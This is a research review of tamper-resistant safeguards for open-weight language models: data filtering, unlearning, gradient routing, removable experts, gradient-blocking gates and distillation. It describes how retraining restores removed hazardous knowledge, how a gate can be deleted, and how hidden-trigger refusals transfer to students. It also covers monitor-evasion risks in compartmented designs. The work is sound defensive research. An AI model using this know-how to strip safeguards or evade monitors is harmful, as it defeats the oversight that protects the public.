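O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 documents on such subjects and had Llama 3.3 70B list the key terms in them. A plain text search then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and needed no further review. An optional second stage runs the flagged documents through a small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 examples to distinguish proxy documents from ordinary biology and general text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

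The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged. That was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter second stage, equivalent to midtraining. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the second stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Nearly half of what the search had flagged in that stage was therefore probably harmless. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, and those trained on filtered data repeated a little text to reach that total.

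A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still score far above chance on WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, they didn't show the model the options together, and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

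The filtered models scored at chance on this second version. On multiple choice they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not quite as low as models with circuit breakers. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not decline overall.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the proxy documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, which had given way within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breakers.

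The retraining is still cheap for an attacker. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which is in line with the forum essay's estimate of $200 to undo such a safeguard. The training text may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. That estimate seems rather uncertain, because an attacker doesn't need the test questions and could start from published papers.

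As well as filtering, they tried adding false documents about biothreats to the second training stage. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt or by search

A model that lacks a fact can still use it after reading it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each easy to answer given the abstract of a particular paper. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering therefore offers little protection if the model can search the web and the dangerous information is easy to find there.

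Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model helped, since it then tended not to answer correctly even when given the abstract. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the loss is limited, because a person who can find the right passage by searching can read it themselves. This is less reassuring when the hard part is combining many passages. The weakness might be useful to a company that hosts its own model, because the company could give vetted users access to a restricted library and give everyone else the model without it.

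### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

A developer who can't afford to pretrain a new model can try unlearning instead, which usually means minimising

$$\ell_f(\theta;D_f)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r).$$

The first term is low when the model does badly on the forget set $D_f$, and the second is low when it still does well on harmless text $D_r$. $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The methods differ mainly in the first term. NPO treats the dangerous text as examples of what not to write, while RMU pushes the model's internal representations of that text towards a random vector.

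The effect of unlearning often disappears when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured "forget quality", the error rate on biothreat questions. Unlearning with RMU raised it from 0.36 to 0.68 for Zephyr-7B. During later fine-tuning on six everyday tasks, such as school maths and sorting news stories by topic, it averaged 0.42, so the model kept less than a fifth of the improvement. The paper also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of what a model had supposedly forgotten.

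Training on maths problems can bring back a model's knowledge of virology, most likely because unlearning never removed it. RMU changes only three layers of the model, as Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, while later training can change all of them. They also mapped how the model's error on the forgotten text varies as its weights change. After unlearning with NPO, the error was high only within a narrow range of weights, so a small change to the weights could restore the knowledge.

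Ordinary fine-tuning may also tend to reverse the weight changes made by unlearning. Wang and colleagues compared the weight change from unlearning with NPO to the change from fine-tuning the original model and found a cosine of −0.92, so the two were almost opposite. When they fine-tuned the unlearned model, its weights moved partly back (a cosine of −0.41 with the unlearning change). This may be because unlearning damages general abilities along with the target knowledge, and any useful training then repairs both.

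### Making unlearning last

If a narrow peak is the problem, a wider one should help. Fan and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which replaces the forget term with its worst value nearby:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big],\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx \ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

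Here $\delta$ is any change to the weights no larger than $\rho$, and it represents an attacker's retraining. The approximation on the right shows that this penalises a steep slope, so the model has to do badly on the dangerous text throughout a neighbourhood of weights. The table gives the error rate on biothreat questions after one pass over a few passages from the forget set.

| Passages used for relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
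|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

SAM clearly slows the recovery but lowers the general knowledge score by two points, and 60 passages still bring back most of what the model had lost.

Wang and colleagues aimed instead at accidental recovery. Their method, ILU, adds a penalty to any unlearning objective $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2.$$

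$D$ is an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier applied to the model's output. The penalty is large if adjusting $w$ would quickly improve performance on $D$. Training therefore favours weights that fine-tuning on $D$ would initially change little.

With school maths as the only such dataset, ILU raised RMU's average forget quality during the six kinds of fine-tuning from 0.42 to 0.65, close to its starting point of 0.68. The benefit extended to the five tasks not used in ILU's training, and using three datasets instead of one did not increase it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU combined with NPO matched TAR's average of 0.70 after about two hours of training, compared with more than five days for TAR.

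ILU did less well against deliberate relearning. After retraining on 60 dangerous passages, forget quality fell to 0.36 with RMU alone, 0.54 with ILU and 0.60 with SAM. These numbers are quite sensitive to the set-up. After retraining on 60 passages, NPO with SAM lost only 0.02 in Wang and colleagues' tests but 0.29 in Fan and colleagues' tests on the same model, though it started from a higher score in the latter. A developer could also distil the unlearned model into a fresh student, which never receives the old weights, or confine the dangerous knowledge to certain parts of the model and delete them before release.

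### Finer filters and active suppression

Two experiments from 2026 tried to improve on removing whole documents. Both used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models small enough to train many times have too little knowledge of weapons to test.

Filtering training data by document discards the harmless parts of removed documents and misses stray medical sentences in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and during training the model saw a blank in place of each and never had to predict it. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater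 effect on larger models.

The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, lost a little of its biology knowledge and kept its other knowledge. When Rathi and Radford retrained it on medical papers, it needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU to catch up with an unfiltered model. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* would suggest.

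They also found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it doesn't know. After training on examples of refusals, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most medical fifth of the text and trained on the rest as usual. Every 50 steps, however, they used discarded documents to take one training step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting the most medical documents. The table shows how much medical text their largest model, with about one billion parameters, then needed to match an unfiltered model.

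| Method | Retraining text (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the budget by about 20 in this model and by only three in a model with 113 million parameters. It barely affected how well the model predicted general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at predicting answers to biology questions than filtering alone did.

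Glarou and Jaggi's model needed only 0.10 million tokens of retraining, while O'Brien and colleagues' models were still resisting after 305 million, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped as soon as the model could predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered one, and a model can probably pick up much of the vocabulary and style from very little text. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, which take longer to learn. Medicine is also a far broader subject than biothreats, so more of it would have remained in the filtered text. A retraining budget is hard to interpret without knowing which score has to recover.

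It is unclear whether filtering keeps getting more effective in much larger models. Filters tend to miss more dangerous text in bigger training sets. If one token in 10,000 were dangerous and a filter caught 99% of them, 15 million dangerous tokens would remain in a corpus of 15 trillion. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues cite one case in which researchers found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, though they add that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why results differ.

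### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried removing dangerous data from a model hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can now download its weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept general coding tasks. It did not filter the original pretraining data, so its intervention was much more limited than O'Brien and colleagues'.

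Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

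Removing the data therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3. As Moonshot wanted, it also avoided raising the limit of what freely available models can do, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, between the two versions of Kimi. But Moonshot compared the versions before anyone had retrained them, so the result doesn't show how easily a later developer could restore the missing 9.5 points.

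### Facts and skills

What the developers tried to remove probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. For example, a model can't easily deduce which mutations helped a particular flu virus spread between mammals, so it won't know them if the few papers that report them are left out of its training data.

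Exploiting a software flaw depends much more on skills a good programmer has anyway, such as reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it fails and trying again after an error. A model can learn these skills from nearly all coding data. Moonshot's test is also close to an open-book exam, since the model gets the code it has to attack, and filtered models did well on open-book questions in biology too. A model that can run its attempts and see the results can also rediscover techniques that nobody taught it, which is much harder in virology without a laboratory.

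Filtering is poorly suited to removing broad tendencies, because a model needs no special facts to be rude or to comply with a request. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of SafeLM, those trained on filtered text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Filtering can also fail on narrow scientific topics. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering out a niche topic failed to give lasting protection, perhaps because the model could infer the missing material from the science that remained.

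They leave open whether filtering can limit abilities such as offensive hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot's result suggests that a much larger cut would require removing some ordinary programming data, which would make the model worse at finding and fixing the flaws that hackers exploit.

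## Properties built into the architecture

Filtering the training data withholds dangerous knowledge from every user of a model, including vaccine researchers and network defenders who have a good use for it. It also has to happen before training, so it can't help with an existing model. Developers can instead gather the dangerous knowledge into one part of the network, keep that part for approved users, and delete it from the version they publish.

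A property is architecturally embedded if it follows from the network's structure and not only from the values of its weights. A model that refuses questions about viruses usually has the same structure as one that answers them, so fine-tuning can turn one into the other by adjusting the weights. If the developer has deleted the part of the network that stored the virology knowledge, anyone fine-tuning the model must teach it that knowledge again. The boundary is a little blurred, because setting a group of weights to zero has the same effect as deleting them.

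"Architecture" can also mean the design of a whole system. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen et al., 2026) argues that robots need safety modules outside the model, because safety training can't guarantee that a dangerous command never reaches the motors. That is reasonable for a manufacturer who controls the whole robot, but a derivative of the model doesn't inherit those modules, just as a derivative of a chatbot's model doesn't inherit the filters around the chatbot.

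Some architectural safeguards are parts that the developer adds, such as a gate that blocks harmful training. These are more vulnerable than safeguards that delete part of the model, because someone who downloads the weights can try to disable an added part but can't use one that is missing from the file.

### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

Ordinary training lets every example change every weight, so what a model knows about a subject ends up spread across the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control this, by blocking some of the gradients from each example so that only a chosen region learns from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply the block directly to the weights, in a version called selective gradient masking:

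$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x).$$

Here $x$ is a training example, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask $m(x)$ has one entry for each weight, equal to 1 if this example may change that weight and 0 if not.

The researchers reserved a small share of a 254-million-parameter model for biology. In each layer, this share was one of the 32 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. They then trained the model on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole network but updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

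The model trained with masking needed 92 million tokens of biology text to predict such text as well as an ordinary model. A strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, a weakly filtered one 85 million, and one treated with the unlearning method RMU only 13 million. Masking made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient, which may explain a little of the masked model's resistance to retraining. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that its general ability equalled the masked model's, both recovered in much the same way in the later stages of retraining.

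Masking resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but it has a clearer advantage when some of the data is mislabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The final model learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Once the labelled text has trained the reserved weights on Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those same weights, which the developer then deletes. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights in larger models, though even the largest model tested was tiny.

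Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add new modules instead of reserving existing weights. In each layer, the block that normally does most of the storing of knowledge becomes a sum,

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is a large core that is always on, every other $E_i$ is a small module for one subject, and the switch $b_i$ is 1 or 0. They trained models of 50 million to five billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations of subjects, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. At every size, switching off a module came close to the effect of filtering out its subject.

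The modules did better than filtering when only half the data had labels. With its modules off, an 800-million-parameter model predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. For a filtered model the figure was 85%. (Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is general English, so even complete ignorance of virology wouldn't bring this to zero.)

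With full labels, a simpler design did nearly as well. Roland and colleagues trained a core model on filtered text and then a LoRA adapter for each subject. Leaving out an adapter withheld its subject about as reliably as switching off a module, which suggests that the structure matters less than keeping the subject out of the shared weights. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens per subject. They also don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would weaken the separation, which matters for any model that people will use.

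Developers can also apply gradient routing to behaviour. If they reward a model for avoiding whatever a monitor flags, the model may learn to evade the monitor. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the monitor's output to decide which part of the network learns a behaviour, so that developers can remove the behaviour later. The paper reports that this can remove unintended behaviour even in cases the monitor would have missed, much as the reserved weights absorbed unlabelled Spanish.

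### Removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for moving dangerous material in a model that has already learned it, when it is too late for masking during pretraining. The method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 40 layers with 256 routed experts each, and the router picks eight per layer for every token.

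The method, called REX, first finds the experts the model uses for the hazardous subject. Jin and colleagues count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and subtract how often it picks the same expert on general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and the copies become the removable experts. The researchers also weaken the originals, by half for biology in Qwen3.5, so that they compete less for hazardous text.

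Training then continues on both hazardous and general text. Both can change the router, but hazardous text can otherwise change only the removable experts, and general text only the original ones. The router cannot send general text to the removable experts. Because the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, they gradually lose some of their knowledge of hazardous material.

Two extra losses train the router. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the removable experts. With the settings for Qwen3.5, the first loss is $6\max(0,\,0.75-\bar z)$ on hazardous text and $\max(0,\,\bar z-0.02)$ on general text. The router therefore pays a penalty whenever the removable experts get less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. The second loss applies only to general text:

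$$L_{\text{rank}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;\delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\big)\big].$$

Here $s_K$ is the router's score for the lowest-ranked original expert that it picks, $h_{\max}$ is its highest score for any removable expert, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If $s_K$ is 2.00 and $h_{\max}$ is 1.95, the loss is 0.05, and it reaches zero once $h_{\max}$ falls to 1.90. The loss is needed because the ban on picking removable experts for general text applies only during training. After training, the removable experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology text across three models, but only 35% to 47% on cybersecurity text, which had much less training material.

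Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the removable experts and apply RMU to what remains. The table shows the share of hazardous biology questions that each model then answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
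| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

Without RMU, deleting the removable experts lowered Qwen3.5's score from 83.2% to 62.9%. The paper's summary reports a much larger drop of 48.4 points, but that figure compares two versions whose other weights had both been through RMU. The removable experts did hold something specific, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score.

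The loss of general ability was moderate. Removing biology lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, more than half of the drop in MMLU score came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the questions. The worst side effect was in Gemma-4, where removing cybersecurity lowered accuracy on school maths from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

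### Fine-tuning by the developer and by everyone else

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out. A developer still has the deleted experts, so it can put them back, fine-tune the whole model and delete them again. During this training, the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to the removable experts, so deleting them also removes much of what the model relearns. Someone who has downloaded the public version has to fine-tune it without those experts. The two methods give very different results for biology.

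| What happened before and after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model fine-tuned, then experts deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Public version fine-tuned directly | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The paper's summary gives the first of these figures for Qwen3.5, 42.8%, but the second row applies to derivatives that other people make. Relative to the original model, the retention ratio for Qwen3.5 is 0.80 when the developer does the fine-tuning, 0.40 when someone else does, and 0.11 for RMU alone. The removal of cybersecurity knowledge survived fine-tuning better, with ratios of 0.71 to 0.74 for public versions that someone fine-tunes directly.

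Judging by the two tables, fine-tuning probably undid the effect of RMU in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, but not the effect of deleting the experts. The public version's score rose almost exactly to its level after deletion and before RMU (63.0% against 62.9% for Qwen3.5, and 64.6% against 64.3% for Intern-S2). Gemma-4 fits this pattern less well, since its score rose only to 55.7%, well short of the 70.2% it had scored at that stage.

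The Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Jin and colleagues also work, used REX in *Safin-1.5* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model. The team added 16 removable experts to each layer to cover both biology and cybersecurity. After the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, 90% of the biology removal remained when the team trained the whole model and then deleted the experts, 40% when it trained the public version directly, and 3% when it used RMU alone. The team then gave the whole model safety training against new attacks. The finished public version answered 43.7% of the biology questions, compared with 82.6% for the model it came from.

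All this fine-tuning used harmless data, so it doesn't show how long the public versions would withstand retraining on hazardous biology, the kind of retraining O'Brien and colleagues did on their filtered models.

### Guards that stay in the model

Safin-1.5 also has a learned "safety state" that the model can draw on at every token. The team trained this state on harmful requests with safe answers and harmless requests with helpful ones, while keeping the rest of the network frozen. The state was not enough by itself, since 82% of attacks that plant false reasoning in the prompt still succeeded against Safin-1, the predecessor that introduced it. The rate fell to 14% in Safin-1.5 only after much more safety training. The state is a separate block of numbers, so someone with the weights could presumably find it and delete it.

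A one-way gate is meant to guard against retraining. Ordinary inputs pass through it in both directions, while prohibited inputs still produce an answer but teach the model nothing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, published one in August that sits after the last layer of the network. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents a token at that point, the gate multiplies it by a single number, and a second layer divides that number out again:

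$$y=(hWh^{\top})\,h,\qquad h=y\,(yWy^{\top})^{-1/3}.$$

The second formula works because $yWy^{\top}$ is the cube of $hWh^{\top}$. $W$ is a fixed matrix, calculated from harmful examples so that $hW$ is close to zero for them and larger for other text. Every term in the gate's own gradient contains $hW$, so the gradient is nearly zero on harmful examples.

However, two layers that cancel in the forward pass also cancel in the backward pass, because the gradient of the second layer grows as $hW$ shrinks. The practical version of the gate therefore uses an explicit rule that discards the gradient whenever the ratio $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ is at or below a threshold.

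Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples from three datasets. On one dataset, the attack success rate of an unguarded Llama rose from 1% to 74%, while the guarded one stayed at 1%. Neither guarded model's rate changed on any dataset. This is a weak test, though, because the developers already had the attacker's examples and had set the threshold to block all of them. The guarded models therefore received no gradient and couldn't learn anything, so the result was close to guaranteed. In four of the six cases, the attack used the same 100 examples from which the developers had calculated $W$.

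On the harder third dataset, the gate also blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, which would hinder legitimate fine-tuning. If a few harmful examples fall outside the blocked region, large enough updates can break the gate. Adding more harmful examples to the calculation doesn't solve this, because eventually no $W$ gives zero for all of them.

The gate's biggest weakness is that anyone with ordinary open weights can remove it. The two layers cancel, so deleting both leaves the model's answers unchanged. Huang and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model. They assume that the developer protects the gate, for instance by encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring calculations, but they discuss fusion only in theory. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers could use the gate more easily, because its customers cannot edit the network.

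### A proposal for compartments that a monitor can watch

Compartments might also help people see what a model is doing. Watts and Sokol (2026) proposed a design for this in November, in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, but have not yet built or tested it. They worry that models such as GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning will miss it.

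In one proposed design, a general "commander" section would do the planning and pass each token to a generalist module or to a specialist in a subject such as virology or hacking. Some experts within the commander would specialise in deception, evading detection or long-term strategy. A monitor would record which parts are active. Use of the virology module alone might only call for closer attention, but heavy use of it together with the experts on evading detection could trigger a shutdown of the module or an alert to staff.

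Watts and Sokol warn that a dangerous skill might settle in the shared sections, or that the model might assemble it from harmless skills. Reinforcement learning might also push skills out of their compartments, so one of their planned experiments penalises a model for using a labelled expert and checks whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere. They advise against concentrating refusals in a few experts, particularly in open-weight models, because anyone could then remove the refusals in the same way that a developer could remove virology.

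### Whether structure lasts longer

The effect of deleting part of a model can survive fine-tuning, but only while the deleted part stays secret. When Jin and colleagues put Qwen3.5's removable experts back, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without retraining. Those experts make up about 3% of the full model's routed experts, so a leak of one fairly small file would undo the removal. Deletion is also pointless if the original model is already public, as it was for all three models they tested. The method would be useful to a developer that applied it before the first release.

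The boundary between parts also doesn't hold perfectly during training. Fine-tuning the whole of Intern-S2 raised its score after deletion from 29.6% to 55.0%, even though the removable experts were present to absorb hazardous knowledge. In the one direct comparison under heavy retraining, selective masking only matched strict filtering. The main reasons to prefer structure to filtering are therefore cost, tolerance of bad labels and the option of keeping a full version of the model.

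A distilled student doesn't inherit its teacher's compartments. The experiments described here did not test distillation, but the designs allow some predictions. A student of the public version can't learn the hazardous knowledge from its teacher, though it may already have that knowledge from its own pretraining. A student of the full version could pick up the hazardous knowledge and store it throughout its ordinary weights, where nobody could cut it out. A one-way gate would probably leave no trace in a student, because the teacher's outputs carry almost no sign of it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the guarded and unguarded models always had the same most likely next token.

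Almost all of this evidence comes from two groups of researchers. Alex Cloud, now at Anthropic, is an author of all four papers on gradient routing and masking, while REX, Safin-1.5 and the one-way gate all come from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The closest thing to an outside test is an experiment by Jin and colleagues, who used Shilov and colleagues' masking rule alone on Intern-S2. Deleting the experts then left a biology score of 68.4%, against 64.3% with the full REX method. But Jin and colleagues applied the rule to a finished model, whereas it was designed for pretraining. No outside group seems to have attacked any of these designs as Qi and colleagues attacked TAR and RepNoise, which proved considerably weaker than reported.

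## What distillation passes from teacher to student

A student model keeps its own architecture, so it does not inherit safeguards built into the teacher's architecture. It learns from the teacher only through the teacher's outputs. How much it can learn depends on the prompts the developers choose, which model writes the answers, and whether the student sees the teacher's probabilities or only its text.

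### Text, probabilities and corrections

Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $q_\theta$ the student's. Sequence distillation is ordinary fine-tuning with the teacher as the author of the examples. The teacher answers a prompt $x$ with text $y$, and the student minimises

$$L_{\text{seq}}=-\sum_k \log q_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

At each position, the student trains only on the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher had a 1% chance of opening with a refusal, 99 answers in 100 contain no sign of that possibility.

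Logit distillation shows the student the whole distribution:

$$L_{\text{logit}}=\sum_k\sum_v p(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{q_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree completely. This loss includes the 1% chance of a refusal every time, even when no refusal is sampled. With unlimited text from the teacher, both losses would teach the student the same thing, so the probabilities mostly add information about rare possibilities that a few thousand sampled answers would miss.

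In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text $\hat y$ and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token:

$$L_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim q_\theta}\Big[\sum_k\sum_v q_\theta(v\mid x,\hat y_{<k})\,\log\frac{q_\theta(v\mid x,\hat y_{<k})}{p(v\mid x,\hat y_{<k})}\Big].$$

The text now includes the student's mistakes, some of which the teacher would never make. The loss also swaps $p$ and $q_\theta$, so it penalizes the student much more for giving high probability to outputs that have almost none under the teacher. Suppose the response to a harmful request can open only with a refusal or "Sure", and the teacher refuses with probability 0.999 but the student with probability 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.50 in the logit version and 2.09 in the on-policy version.

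### Knowledge and a hidden trigger

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* also tested whether students learn what their teacher knows. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned some teachers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that included the ones they later used as a test. They trained other teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. Each teacher then trained two students from the Qwen or Gemma family, one its own size and one smaller. The students learned from either 3,000 sequences of numbers or answers to 3,000 everyday questions, using either the text or the teacher's probabilities. The table gives averages over four students.

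| Training data | GPQA accuracy | Refusals when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| None (original students) | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Numbers, text only | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Numbers, probabilities | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| Everyday answers, text only | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Everyday answers, probabilities | 31.1% | 57.5% |

Only a little of the knowledge passed through each of the four channels. After training on everyday answers, Gemma-4B acquired about 19% of its teacher's gain on GPQA, whether it trained on text or probabilities. When trained on probabilities, it acquired 85% of its teacher's triggered refusals.

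The GPQA gains also call for some caution because they are small. The test has 198 questions, so three percentage points are about six more correct answers, and most results come from a single training run. In a control test on Qwen3-0.6B, numbers from a teacher that had never been trained for GPQA raised the score by two points, and numbers from the GPQA teacher raised it by three and a half. The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, is stronger. The same student scored 56.3% after training on numbers from a teacher trained for that test, and 47.4% when the teacher hadn't been. The two Gemma students hardly improved on ARC-Challenge by any route.

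A student can learn a property only from text on which the teacher's probabilities differ from those of the model the teacher was made from. Fine-tuning on science questions shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly almost everywhere, including on numbers. If the shift contributed a KL divergence of 0.001 at each of 300,000 positions, the total would be 300, which is enough for a student to learn from. When a behavior depends on a trigger, the developers train the teacher to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. The divergence on text without the trigger is therefore close to zero at every position, and adding more of that text doesn't help the student learn the behavior.

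The average of 57.5% is for the trigger that transferred most easily, a set of common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". Everyday questions often contain one of these words, which presumably raised the teacher's probability of refusing slightly but rarely made it refuse. Across all four triggers, students trained on probabilities for everyday answers refused 31% of the time. A developer could easily miss even the strongest transfer, because the students worded their refusals differently from the teachers. Mansurov and colleagues first searched the students' answers for the exact sentence that the teachers used to refuse, and found it in none of them.

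Ordinary refusals are also conditional, since harmful requests trigger them. A student trained only on a teacher's answers to maths problems therefore has little chance to learn which requests the teacher refuses.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than before. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

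A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of how each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of that movement along $\Delta$ is proportional to

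$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore either moves towards the teacher or does not move, whatever the text is about. This argument requires the two models to have started from the same weights, because otherwise adding $\Delta$ to the student would have no particular meaning.

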